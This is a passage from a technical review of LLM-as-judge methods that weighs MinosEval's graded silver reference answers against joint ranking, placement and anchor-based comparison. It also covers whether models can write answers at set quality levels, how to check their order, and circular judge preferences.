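With silver answers, rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5, which gives the most weight to the top of the list, rose from 54.6 to 58.7 on AlignBench_Minos and from 67.9 to 73.5 on GaokaoBench_Minos. Silver answers should therefore also help someone who only wants to pick the best few candidates.

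Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since the gain appeared in all three datasets. On ANTIQUE_S5, it was also large compared with the variation between the five samples. The standard deviation of rho was 0.8 points with silver answers and 3.1 without. Fan and colleagues give no such measure for the Chinese datasets, so the size of the gain there is less certain. On AlignBench_Minos, ranking with silver answers beat plain joint ranking by 6.7 points and pairwise judging, the best alternative, by 4.5.

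Besides the silver answers, the prompts differ in one small way. Only the plain prompt includes an instruction to judge quality alone and ignore the models' names. Any effect of that instruction should help the plain ranking, so this difference probably doesn't explain the gain.

A more serious uncertainty is which model served as the judge. Fan and colleagues write that all methods in the main experiments used GPT-4, but their main results for MinosEval are identical to the ones they list elsewhere for GPT-4o. If the baselines ran on the older GPT-4, some of MinosEval's gain would come from the better model. It seems more likely that they wrote "GPT-4" to mean GPT-4o, because they also name GPT-4o as the model behind one of the other methods.

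On ANTIQUE_S5, Fan and colleagues also tried Prometheus 2 and Auto-J, two models trained to grade answers. The models reached 57.0 and 55.2, well below plain joint ranking. Both scored the candidates one at a time, although they can also compare pairs. The researchers conclude that joint ranking with a strong general model may be more cost-effective than using a smaller specialised judge.

### A loss on factual questions

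The gain is smaller when silver answers are used for every question, without any sorting. On all of AlignBench_Minos, rho rose only from 51.5 to 54.0.

Silver answers seem to have lowered rho on factoid questions by about three points. With silver answers, the published average rho was 60.1 on the 384 non-factoid questions and 54.0 on all 683, so it must have been about 46 on the 299 factoid questions. Plain joint ranking reached 49.0 on those questions.

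Fan and colleagues write that joint ranking with silver answers generalises better than key-point scoring. This is true, since the same calculation implies a rho of only about 12 for key-point scoring on non-factoid questions. But on factoid questions, joint ranking appears to do worse with silver answers than without them. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that a model can hardly write a bad answer to a factual question without inventing errors, which the judge then reads alongside the truth.

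Key-point scoring also hides the benefit of silver answers in some of the overall results. On all ANTIQUE_S5 questions together, MinosEval scored 68.8, barely above the 68.6 for plain joint ranking. Fan and colleagues attribute this to sorting errors, the small number of candidates and the obvious differences in quality between them. The averages suggest another cause, which is that poor key-point scoring almost cancelled out the gain from silver answers. Silver answers added about seven points on the non-factoid four-fifths of the questions, but on the remaining fifth, key-point scoring reached only about 40, compared with about 69 for plain joint ranking.

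The advantage also disappears when ranking models instead of individual answers. Fan and colleagues used MinosEval and AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark based on pairwise comparisons, to rank six models on AlignBench_Minos. Each method swapped one pair of neighbours relative to the human order. MinosEval put GPT-3.5 ahead of InternLM2, and AlpacaEval put Qwen2.5 ahead of GLM-4. Many errors on single questions average out over hundreds of questions, so silver answers matter more for ranking individual answers, such as six jokes, than for ranking six models.

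### Why placement did worse than plain joint ranking

Fan and colleagues also ran LINKAGE, which places each candidate among five references. On non-factoid questions, its rho was 48.3 on AlignBench_Minos and 52.0 on GaokaoBench_Minos. Plain joint ranking, without graded references, scored 5 points higher on AlignBench_Minos and 25 points higher on GaokaoBench_Minos.

Ties are a possible cause, though this is inferred from the method and Fan and colleagues did not measure it. Five references create six positions, so six candidates avoid a tie only if exactly one lands in each. If they landed at random, that would happen for 1.5% of questions (6!/6⁶), and competent answers are likely to cluster more.

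Such ties can lower rho substantially. If a judge correctly places the weakest candidate last but ties the other five, and the evaluator breaks that tie at random, the average rho is only 43, even though the judge made no mistake. If the judge correctly separates the best three from the worst three but ties the candidates within each group, the average is 77. Fan and colleagues avoided ties in pointwise scoring by using two decimal places and resolved them in pairwise judging with an extra comparison, but they don't describe how they handled ties for LINKAGE.

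Ties probably aren't the whole explanation. Both English datasets have two to four candidates per question, yet placement trailed plain joint ranking by 11 points on ANTIQUE_S5 and by less than one point on TREC-DL-NF_S5.

The prompts may account for some of the difference. Unlike the joint-ranking prompt, the printed placement prompt has no separate place for the gold reference. A gold reference should be especially useful for exam questions, which would fit the large gap on GaokaoBench_Minos. The placement prompt also has no worked examples of the judging task, and such examples raised rho by as much as 12 points in the LINKAGE experiments. Fan and colleagues therefore compared joint ranking with a weak version of placement.

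At the top of the list, placement did almost as well as plain joint ranking on AlignBench_Minos, with a rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5 of 54.3 compared with 54.6. On WebGLM, too, placement was better at finding the best answer than at ordering the rest.

### Errors and missing controls

Fan and colleagues examined 200 errors, half of them on non-factoid questions, and identified five causes. Two of these, faulty key points and wrong judgments about what a candidate implies, arise only in key-point scoring. The other three are misclassifying the question, writing silver answers that fail as examples (for instance, because an answer doesn't fit its label), and ranking the candidates wrongly. Better silver answers would remove only some of the errors, because a judge can rank candidates wrongly even when the silver answers are good.

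Judges often favor long answers, but MinosEval's rankings did not favor them more than human rankings did. For non-factoid questions, the answers that people ranked first averaged 637 in length, presumably in characters, and those they ranked last averaged 459. For MinosEval, the averages were 627 and 483. Without the same figures for plain joint ranking, we can't tell whether the silver answers contributed to this result.

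The experiments also don't show which property of the silver answers produces the gain. Fan and colleagues always used five levels and never tried three, or only the lowest two. They also didn't give the judge five answers without labels or with shuffled labels. If shuffled labels worked just as well, the benefit would come from seeing more answers to the question, not from knowing which ones are good. Repeating the ranking without silver answers, using the same total compute, would be another useful control.

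Fan and colleagues did vary the model. With manual sorting, the complete method reached the following scores on all AlignBench_Minos questions:

| Model | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 51.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.4 |

The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o is larger than any gain from silver answers on these questions. Plain joint ranking scored 51.5 in the main experiment, which is also better than the complete method with GPT-3.5. But Fan and colleagues didn't report plain joint ranking for the other three models, so we can't tell from the table whether weaker judges benefit more from silver answers, as the LINKAGE results suggested. All four models date from 2023 or 2024. A current judge may already distinguish good answers from mediocre ones, in which case silver answers would help it less.

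Finally, only some of the questions are creative. AlignBench_Minos includes role-play and writing requests, but its non-factoid group also includes literature questions, such as one about the themes of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The exam questions have model answers, and the high rho of 76.7 without any silver answers suggests that a good judge can largely infer the standard from them. ANTIQUE mostly contains requests for explanations and advice. Fan and colleagues give no separate results for jokes, stories or other creative writing.

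### Related experiments and newer judges

Nobody appears to have repeated the MinosEval comparison with a judge from 2026. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton, 2025) describes the most similar method. A model also writes five answers, but in a different order. It writes the worst and best possible answers first, then writes others that fall between two existing answers in quality.

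The judge then compared each candidate with each of the five answers. For every comparison, the researchers calculated the probability that the judge would call the candidate better, worse or similar, and combined the results as follows, where i is the level of the silver answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

score = sum over i of i × [p(better than answer i) − p(worse than answer i)]

So beating the best silver answer counts five times as much as beating the worst. The score doesn't depend on the other candidates, and the probabilities make exact ties unlikely, which solves the main problem with placement. But six candidates require 30 comparisons for each quality the evaluator wants to measure.

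Lawrence and colleagues tested this on summaries, dialogue and stories. The stories came from HANNA, a collection with human ratings, and the judges were two small models:

| Method | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 25 | 31 |
| Pairwise comparison of the candidates (PairS) | 30 | 29 |
| Scoring weighted by probability (G-Eval) | 38 | 33 |
| Comparison with five silver answers | 43 | 34 |

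The figures are average correlations for the stories. Silver answers helped the Llama judge considerably and the Mistral judge hardly at all. In dialogue, comparing the candidates in pairs worked better than using silver answers with both judges. The researchers did not test joint ranking, so their results support using silver answers in creative writing but do not show that they improve on the strongest simple method.

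They tested different numbers of silver answers, using the Llama judge on summaries. The average correlation was 34.8 with two, 36.6 with three, 37.4 with five and 37.8 with nine. If the same pattern holds for joint ranking, MinosEval's choice of five is reasonable and a longer list would add little.

Comparing rival answers can give a judge much of the same information as graded examples. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of whether answers in 47 languages sound native, judges improved more when they saw two rival answers together than when they scored one answer with three graded examples in the prompt. This may be why silver answers added only a few points in MinosEval, where the judge could already compare six rival answers.

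Lail and Markham tested newer judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a benchmark in which the judge scores four answers separately and must give the best one the highest score. They gave the judges one or two scored examples from other questions. For GPT-5.4, this raised accuracy by one to two percentage points, from 71.7%. Averaging eight scores for each answer raised it to 81.5%, and adding the examples to that made almost no difference (81.7% at best).

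This result is weaker evidence against MinosEval than it may seem, because the examples came from other questions. Such examples can show the judge how to use a scoring scale, but joint ranking has no scale. They can't show what a mediocre answer to the question being judged looks like, which is the purpose of a silver answer. The result does make the missing control more important, because repeating the judgment helped far more than adding examples.

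Examples from the same question have limits too. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges graded solutions to mathematics problems, and each prompt included one strong and one weak human solution to the same problem. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the right grade to 58.5% of model-written solutions but only 38.3% of human ones, and Qwen 3.5 Plus showed nearly the same gap. Mathematics is far from creative writing, but MinosEval's gain may not carry over to jokes written by people, since models wrote all the candidates in its two Chinese datasets.

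Researchers have used graded silver answers for other purposes. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) includes a prompt for writing three answers to the same request, worth about 2–3, 5–6 and 8–9 points on a given criterion. These answers serve as calibration examples for a judge. *EvoRS* (2026) lists LINKAGE among the ranking methods that could supply rewards for training models on open-ended tasks. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (2026) trains small ranking models on sets of five explanations, from gold to nonsense. Overlap in quality between neighbouring levels accounted for 45% of the cases where those models still disagreed with the intended order.

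## Can a model write a mediocre answer on request?

Models can write answers that people would rank in roughly the requested order, but the evidence comes from student essays. The results were best when the model was given real essays at each level to imitate, and a model writing a silver answer usually has no such examples. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report checking whether their silver answers came out in the intended order, although Fan and colleagues traced some ranking errors to poor silver answers.

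### Three ways to ask for a level

The simplest way to request a quality level is with an adjective, as MinosEval does, but adjectives are vague. For example, the same Chinese label for the middle level is translated as "Fair" in MinosEval's published prompt for writing the answers and as "moderate" in its prompt for ranking the candidates.

With so little guidance, a model may make an answer worse in the easiest way, by shortening it or adding obvious errors. Suppose the Excellent answer is "The baker quit because she couldn't make enough dough" and the Poor one is "The baker qiut becuase she couldnt make enuogh dough". The second joke is as funny as the first, so comparing them would lead the judge to penalise misspellings, which the candidates probably don't contain, and wouldn't help it judge humour.

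The second way is to name the flaw that each level should have, as Yang and colleagues did for LINKAGE. They also require in their prompt a "very significant" gap in quality between the levels, but the top two answers in one of its worked examples are too close. The question is why water doesn't fall off a round Earth. The gold answer explains that gravity pulls everything towards the Earth's centre, and the next answer says that gravity holds us and the water down. Both are correct, and some readers would prefer the shorter one. Hardly anyone trying to answer the question would write the worst answer, which is about carbon dioxide dissolving in raindrops.

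The third option is a scoring rubric, which describes what earns each score on one criterion. It gives the model the most guidance, but only about that criterion. An answer written to score 2 for clarity could still be original and funny, and a judge of overall quality might be right to prefer it to an answer written to score 4. The model may also repeat the rubric's wording instead of writing an answer that has the quality described.

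### The Feedback Collection

In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) used rubrics to have GPT-4 write answers at every score from 1 to 5. They believed they were the first to get deliberately poor and middling answers from GPT-4 in this way. They needed examples of every quality to train an open judge model, also called Prometheus.

The researchers wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand the set to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions for each rubric and five answers to each instruction, one for each score, for a total of 100,000 answers. They called the dataset the Feedback Collection.

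For each answer, GPT-4 received the instruction, the rubric, a reference answer with a score of 5 and the target score. To prevent some of the failures described above, the prompt instructed GPT-4 to base the quality on the rubric and not on length, to write as many sentences as the reference contained, and to avoid the rubric's keywords. In the same call, GPT-4 wrote feedback explaining why the answer deserved its score. In early trials, GPT-4 had been asked to generate all the parts of the dataset at once, and the answers for different scores had come out too similar.

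Most of the checks concerned other properties of the dataset. The answers were about 200 tokens long at every score, their wording was moderately varied, and the rubrics' descriptions became steadily more positive from score 1 to score 5. These results don't show that an answer written to score 3 deserves a 3.

The tests of Prometheus provide better evidence. Kim and colleagues made a test set in the same way as the training data and had several judges score it. GPT-4's scores correlated at about 0.74 (Pearson's r) with the scores it had been told to aim for when writing the answers. When GPT-4 scored other models' answers repeatedly, the correlation between its own scores was 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the benchmark. Inconsistent judging therefore probably explains only part of the mismatch, and some answers must have missed their targets. The size of the test set implies that it had only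 one answer per instruction, in which case the result can't show whether five answers to the same question would be in the right order.

After training, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the intended scores, higher than GPT-4's. But on three benchmarks of answers that models had written normally, its correlation with GPT-4's scores was only about 0.47. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because the instructions in their data were longer and more detailed. Another possibility is that GPT-4 has characteristic ways of writing an answer meant to score 2 or 4, which Prometheus learned to recognise but which rarely occur in ordinary answers.

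People scored 45 answers, some of them from this test set, and their scores correlated with Prometheus's at 0.90. Kim and colleagues don't report how well the human scores matched the intended ones, a comparison that would have tested the labels.

They also proposed showing the judge a reference answer worth 1 as well as one worth 5, but didn't try it because the model's prompt length was limited. LINKAGE and MinosEval later put whole sets of graded answers in the prompt.

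### Essays written to a set score

Developers of essay-scoring software need examples at every score, but real essays are often scarce at some scores. This shortage has led to more direct tests of whether models can write at a specified quality level.

*Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* (Wolfe and Barber, 2026) started with 96 essays by US ninth-graders, 24 at each point on a four-point scale. A language model wrote three imitations of each essay, using a different method each time. Expert raters then scored all 384 texts without being told the intended scores or which texts were written by students.

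| Essays | How the model wrote them | Exact agreement with the intended score | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 71% | 0.75 |
| "Predict next" | Took notes on one real essay to predict a second, then wrote from the notes | 72% | 0.74 |
| "Sentence" | Reworded a real essay sentence by sentence, keeping its errors | 59% | 0.68 |
| "25 examples" | Saw 24 real essays and 25 failed imitations, then wrote a new essay | 54% | 0.58 |

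Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Two human raters had a kappa of 0.75 on the real essays, so that is about as high as an imitation could be expected to score. The best method came very close, although the differences in kappa between the four groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

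How reliably the essays hit their intended level depended on the method and the score. With the "25 examples" method, only 29% of the essays meant to earn the top score did so, compared with 92% of real ones. Wolfe and Barber found that this method tended to produce less coherent and organised essays. With the other two methods, agreement was similar to that for real essays at the top and bottom scores but differed considerably at the two middle scores. The "predict next" essays meant to earn a 3 also scored too low on average. These results at the middle scores are a concern for graded references, because most of the levels in a five-level set are in the middle.

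These results are close to a best case, since every method used real essays with the intended score.

In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) tested how well models can write to a target score when given only descriptions of quality. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 write school essays to target scores for several qualities at once, such as content, organisation and correct spelling and grammar. Some prompts only contrasted strong and weak writing, while others quoted the rubric's description of each target score. They also tried both kinds of prompt with five scored student essays as examples. The table shows the average weighted kappa between the target scores and those given by an automated scorer.

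| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong–weak contrast | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Strong–weak contrast, with examples | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Description of each score | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Description of each score, with examples | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Examples helped with both kinds of prompt. Describing each score worked better than the simple contrast, except when Claude had examples. The choice of model mattered at least as much, since Claude did better with the worst prompt than GPT-5.4 did with the best.

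Both models controlled the essays' content better than their form. With score descriptions and examples, Claude's average kappa was 0.70 for content qualities and 0.46 for qualities of form, such as organisation and word choice.

Claude's weak essays also had different faults from real ones. With the contrast prompt, they contained 12.6 capitalisation errors per 100 words, compared with 0.65 in real essays of the same level. They also had about 50% more spelling mistakes and averaged 1.5 clauses per sentence, compared with 3.2. Real weak writers tend to produce long, tangled sentences with a few errors, whereas Claude wrote short, simple sentences with many errors. An automated scorer may misjudge machine-written essays, so the kappas are less certain than they would be with human raters, but these error counts don't depend on the scorer.

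Do and colleagues also trained small models on real essays and their scores, which raised the average kappa to as much as 0.67. The trained models had the opposite problem and put far too few mistakes in their weak essays. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) describes a possible remedy, training the model on texts with the errors marked. The resulting essays had broadly the same kinds of errors as real learners' essays at the same level, though still not the same number.

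A model's answer can also be above the requested level on one criterion and below it on another. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored 24 Korean essays by models asked to write at one of three school levels, along with six student essays. The models' essays scored higher on average for organisation and formal features, but the students' essays came first or tied for first on both creativity criteria. The study explicitly does not treat the scores as evidence that the models wrote at the requested levels.

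Two levels are much easier to separate than five. *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025) describes a test in which a GPT model wrote adequate and inadequate answers to open questions and then graded them itself. Its grades matched the intended ones in 92 to 96% of cases. But the model may have recognised the kind of flaw it tends to write, so this match is weaker evidence than agreement with a human.

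The top label can be wrong too, because an answer labeled "Excellent" may be only the best that the model can write. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) used a trained scoring model to compare creative writing by people and language models. It found that the language models of early 2025 could not reliably write as well as award-winning authors or graduate writing students, especially without detailed content in the prompt. Newer models may have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

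None of these studies had people check whether jokes or stories that a model wrote at set quality levels came out in the intended order, so it is unknown how well the essay results carry over to creative answers.

### How to check the order

An evaluator can test a set of silver answers in an afternoon:

1. Choose about 50 questions of the kind to be evaluated and generate five silver answers to each.
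2. Remove the labels and shuffle the five answers separately for each question.
3. Have at least two people order them from best to worst without consulting each other. If that is too expensive, use a model from a different developer than the one that wrote the answers.
4. For each question, calculate Kendall's tau between the intended order and the order each rater gave, then average the results.
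5. For each pair of neighbouring levels, count how often the raters put the supposedly better answer first.

The fifth step is needed because a high average tau can hide levels that raters can't tell apart. Five answers form ten pairs. Suppose raters always put the Excellent answer first and the Bad one last but order the three in between at random. They get seven pairs right every time and the other three half the time, so the average tau is 0.7 even though the set has only three distinguishable levels. Counting how often raters order each neighbouring pair correctly would reveal this, because they would put Good above Fair, and Fair above Poor, only about half the time. With 50 questions and one rater, random ordering would get a given pair right 35 or more times with a probability of less than 1%.

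Agreement among the raters is a standard for judging the result, as it was for Wolfe and Barber. If two people rank the same jokes very differently, a low tau may reflect differences in taste rather than a failure by the model.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a similar check, but on GPT-4o's scores for ordinary candidates, not silver answers. The researchers took 50 pairs of answers to which GPT-4o had given different scores and shuffled all 100 answers. A human annotator then marked which of the rubric's criteria each answer met, without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. The human and GPT-4o preferred the same answer in 48 of the 50 pairs. Agreement would probably be lower for neighbouring silver answers, because the pairs in this study could include answers that were far apart in quality.

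Sorting the silver answers by word count and calculating tau for that order makes the check more informative and requires no raters. If length alone largely reproduces the labels, a judge could learn to reward length.

The other check is to mix a few real candidates into each shuffled set. Five excellent jokes could be in the right order, giving a tau of 1, but the labels would be wrong if the "Bad" joke was better than most candidates. If the raters place nearly all the real candidates below the "Bad" answer, or nearly all between "Poor" and "Bad", the set doesn't cover the range of quality that the judge needs to distinguish.

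If raters often reverse two neighbouring levels, the evaluator can merge them or rewrite the prompt to specify a clearer difference. If only a few sets are out of order, relabelling them in the order the raters chose is simpler.

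## Which quality levels tell the judge most?

For placement, the most useful references are close in quality to the candidates and divide them into groups of similar size. A reference that nearly every candidate beats adds almost nothing to the ranking. The evidence for joint ranking is less direct because nobody appears to have compared different sets of quality levels for it.

### How many candidates a set of references can separate

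With m references, candidates can land in m + 1 gaps, and two candidates in the same gap tie. If a gap holds a share s of all candidates, the probability that two randomly chosen candidates both land in it is s². The sum of these squares is the chance of a tie, so the chance that placement separates the two candidates is

P(separated) = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ₊₁²)

This is highest when every gap holds the same share.

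| References | Shares of candidates in the gaps | Chance of separating two candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the middle | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One, worse than 90% of candidates | 9/10, 1/10 | 0.18 |
| Five, evenly spread | 1/6 in each of six gaps | 5/6 |
| Five, with all candidates near the top | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1/2 |

One reference can separate at most half of all pairs of candidates, while five can separate up to five-sixths. But if half the candidates beat the Excellent answer and the other half fall between Excellent and Good, five references do no better than one, because the four lower ones have no effect on the ranking.

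By the same formula, adding a reference that splits a gap holding share s of the candidates into parts a and b lowers the chance of a tie there from s² to a² + b², a reduction of 2ab. A reference that splits a gap holding 60% of the candidates into equal halves lowers the chance by 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18. Using a terrible joke as a reference to split the bottom 10% into 8% and 2% lowers it by about 0.003.

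These limits don't apply to joint ranking, where the judge can order two jokes that both beat every reference. References can make that order more accurate only by showing which differences matter, and the formula doesn't measure how well references at a given level show this.

### Very strong and very weak models make poor anchors

Benchmarks often rank models by comparing each one with a single fixed model, called the anchor, because comparing every pair is expensive. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They used 22 models and the 750 questions of Arena-Hard-v2.0, which include 250 creative writing requests. Five open judge models each compared every pair on every question, for 866,250 comparisons in total. Each verdict was a clear loss, a slight loss, a tie, a slight win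 or a clear win.

The researchers then treated each model in turn as the anchor and ranked all 22 using only the comparisons with that anchor. They used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the one from all pairs and the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. The table shows some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. "Informative" is the share of cases in which two models got different verdicts against the anchor on the same question.

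| Anchor | Informative | Tau with all-pairs ranking | Tau with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, the strongest model | 45.5% | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, a weak model | 50.9% | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a middling model | 57.8% | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini, the most informative anchor | 61.1% | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Average of all 22 | 57.1% | 0.901 | 0.480 |

Agreement with the all-pairs ranking is highest when the anchor is a mid-ranked model, and it falls as the anchor's rank approaches the best or the worst.

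The evidence is clearest at the strong end, where o3 was the worst anchor with all five judges, whether results were compared with the all-pairs ranking or the human one. Results at the weak end were less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was a better anchor than average with two of the judges, but in a repeat on AlpacaEval with 11 models, using the much weaker Falcon 40B as the anchor gave the lowest tau with the all-pairs ranking (0.600).

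The informative share uses the separation formula with verdicts in place of gaps. If the judge could say only "better" or "worse", a single anchor could separate at most about half of all pairs, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues also point out. With five possible verdicts, the maximum rises to about four-fifths, which is why the best anchors could exceed 50%. An evaluator with only one good reference could therefore get more from it by asking how much better or worse each candidate is.

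For o3, even 45.5% overstates the information in the ranking. The model beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 questions. On those questions, two of the other models could differ only in whether they lost slightly or clearly, and the ranking method ignored this because it counted only wins, ties and losses. The informative share for o3 was therefore probably below a quarter.

Informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well different anchors reproduced the all-pairs ranking, so it is a useful but incomplete guide. For example, Gemma 3 27B was the best anchor in the table but only the thirteenth most informative of the 22.

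The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst anchor to the best raised tau with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When the judges compared all pairs, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18.

### What an uninformative anchor costs

An evaluator needs more questions when the anchor separates few candidates. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many questions they would need to show that one model is better than another, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false positive. The win rate in the table excludes questions on which both models got the same verdict against the anchor.

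| True win rate | Informative questions needed | Total with 61% informative | Total with 45% informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

Even with the best anchor, the benchmark's 750 questions are too few to detect a 55% win rate. When 54% of comparisons are informative, a test that also uses the size of each difference in verdicts reduces the number of questions needed from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than the benchmark has.

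Using more questions can compensate for an average anchor. With about 600 questions, single-anchor rankings agreed with the human ranking, on average across anchors, nearly as well as the all-pairs ranking did. But with o3 as the anchor, agreement stayed far lower however many questions the researchers used. Someone ranking six jokes for one request has only one question, so they can't compensate this way.

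More anchors also help. In an appendix, Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with one random anchor and added others one at a time, averaging over 40 random orders. The mean tau with the all-pairs ranking was 0.92 for one anchor and rose towards 1, which it had to reach once all 22 models were anchors. That whole gain was smaller than the gain from using a random model as the single anchor (0.92) instead of the strongest one (0.82). The added anchors were random, so the experiment doesn't compare anchors at different levels with the same number of middling ones, which would be the closest test of a graded set.

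The anchors in this study were whole models, not answers written to a set quality level. A model that is best on average still writes some mediocre answers, and o3 lost to at least one rival on about a third of the questions. An Excellent silver answer is supposed to be excellent on every question. If silver answers do consistently match their intended levels, which is uncertain, the ones at the extremes should separate even fewer candidates than o3 did.

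### Good, bad or mixed examples

Researchers have also varied the quality of scored examples in the prompt of a judge that scores one answer at a time. Unlike silver references, these examples usually answer a different question from the one being judged.

Lail and Markham, who found that scored examples helped GPT-5.4 only slightly, also varied the type of example. The table shows how often the judge picked the best of four answers.

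| Example in the prompt | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good, one bad | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

A bad example did best when the judge scored each answer once. Lail and Markham suggest that a judge may find it easier to tell an answer from a known bad one than to match it to a good one. But the differences between the types of example are small compared with each figure's margin of error, which is about two points. An example from another category was as useful as a good one from the same category, so the judge probably learned something about the scale in general. The categories were factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, following precise instructions and safety, and did not include creative writing.

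With weaker judges, a mix of levels made a bigger difference. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), Llama models scored interview answers. Using only good examples reinforced the models' tendency to score too high, while using only bad ones left them without a standard for the top of the scale. Three examples, from near the bottom, the middle and near the top of the range, raised weighted kappa on one interview question from 0.215 to 0.363. With four or five examples, agreement fell again because the models' scores moved towards the score of whichever example came last.

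*CLIN* (2026), a study of creativity in short Persian literary texts, is the only direct comparison of quality levels for creative work. It compared examples that people had scored highest, examples they had scored lowest, and a mix of high, medium and low. The mix worked best, but it didn't improve on a prompt without examples, and in several cases agreement with human judgments fell. The main judge was GPT-4.1, which the researchers chose because it had done best with examples in a pilot.

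Examples can still do more than correct the scale. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three open judges scored answers to health questions in three Indian languages. Adding human-rated examples to the prompt raised their average correlation with human raters from 0.081 to 0.122. One judge already trained on human ratings reached 0.184 with examples in its prompt. Adjusting trained judges' scores afterwards to fit the human scale never produced the same gain. This is encouraging for joint ranking, which has no scale to correct, although all these correlations are very low and the examples had gold human ratings.

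These studies suggest that a mix of levels works better than examples from one end, but mostly for weak judges. They provide little evidence about how many levels to use or how far apart the levels should be. Yang and colleagues' test of different grade mixes in placement was also inconclusive, because the mix that did best on one dataset did worse than an even mix on the other.

### When preferences go in circles

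Ranking candidates by comparing each one with a reference assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive. If the judge prefers joke A to the reference and the reference to joke C, it should also prefer A to C. Judges sometimes violate this assumption, and the ranking then depends on which reference the evaluator used.

A judge doesn't have to be careless for this to happen. Suppose it prefers whichever joke is better on most of three criteria:

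| | Wordplay | Surprise | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Joke B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Joke C | Worst | Middle | Best |

A beats B on wordplay and brevity, B beats C on wordplay and surprise, and C beats A on surprise and brevity. If B is the reference, A beats it and C loses to it, so A ranks above C. Yet the judge prefers C to A in a direct comparison. With A or C as the reference, the ranking of the other two jokes is also the reverse of the judge's direct preference.

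In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often such inconsistencies occur on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, inconsistencies occurred on 4.0% of questions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23% in every case. These figures include inconsistent ties, such as A beating B and B beating C while A and C tie. When the researchers stopped treating near-even verdicts as ties, the rate was below 3% for both judges.

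Both judges are old, but some newer ones have the same problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circular preferences on long answers to questions in 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that studies consistently find circular preferences to be common, and worse for weaker judges.

Small inconsistencies can add up to noticeably different rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using a different one as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. Some of these changes may be swaps between models of almost equal quality. Ranking the models using comparisons between all pairs raised Kendall's tau with the human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, after a correction for answer length.

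The judge's inconsistencies come partly from its preference for answers in a certain position in the prompt. Judging each pair in both orders, instead of choosing one at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies by 17 to 44%. Asking it to reason before giving a verdict made it less consistent. Among similar models, its inconsistency rate rose from 8% to 19%, even though the verdicts depended less on position. A checklist of criteria lowered the rate only slightly.

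Placement and joint ranking can't produce circular results, because the judge returns a single position or a single order, but the underlying preferences may still be inconsistent. In the Wi-Fi example from the LINKAGE experiments, placement put an answer above three references that had beaten it in pairwise comparison.

There is also a conflict between information and reliability. The references that separate the most candidates are close to them in quality, which is where judges are least consistent. A simple model suggests that closeness is usually still worth it. Suppose a judge compares each candidate with one reference and is right with probability q, independently each time. Two candidates on opposite sides of the reference come out in the right order with probability q² and in the wrong order with probability (1 − q)², a difference of 2q − 1. For two candidates on the same side, errors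 favour either order equally. On average, then,

share of pairs in the right order − share in the wrong order = P(separated) × (2q − 1)

A middle-quality reference that the judge compares correctly with candidates 80% of the time scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A terrible reference that 90% of candidates beat scores 0.18 × 0.98 = 0.18, even if the judge is right 99% of the time. The middle reference scores higher as long as the judge's accuracy on it is above about 68%.

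### Showing a score and showing an answer

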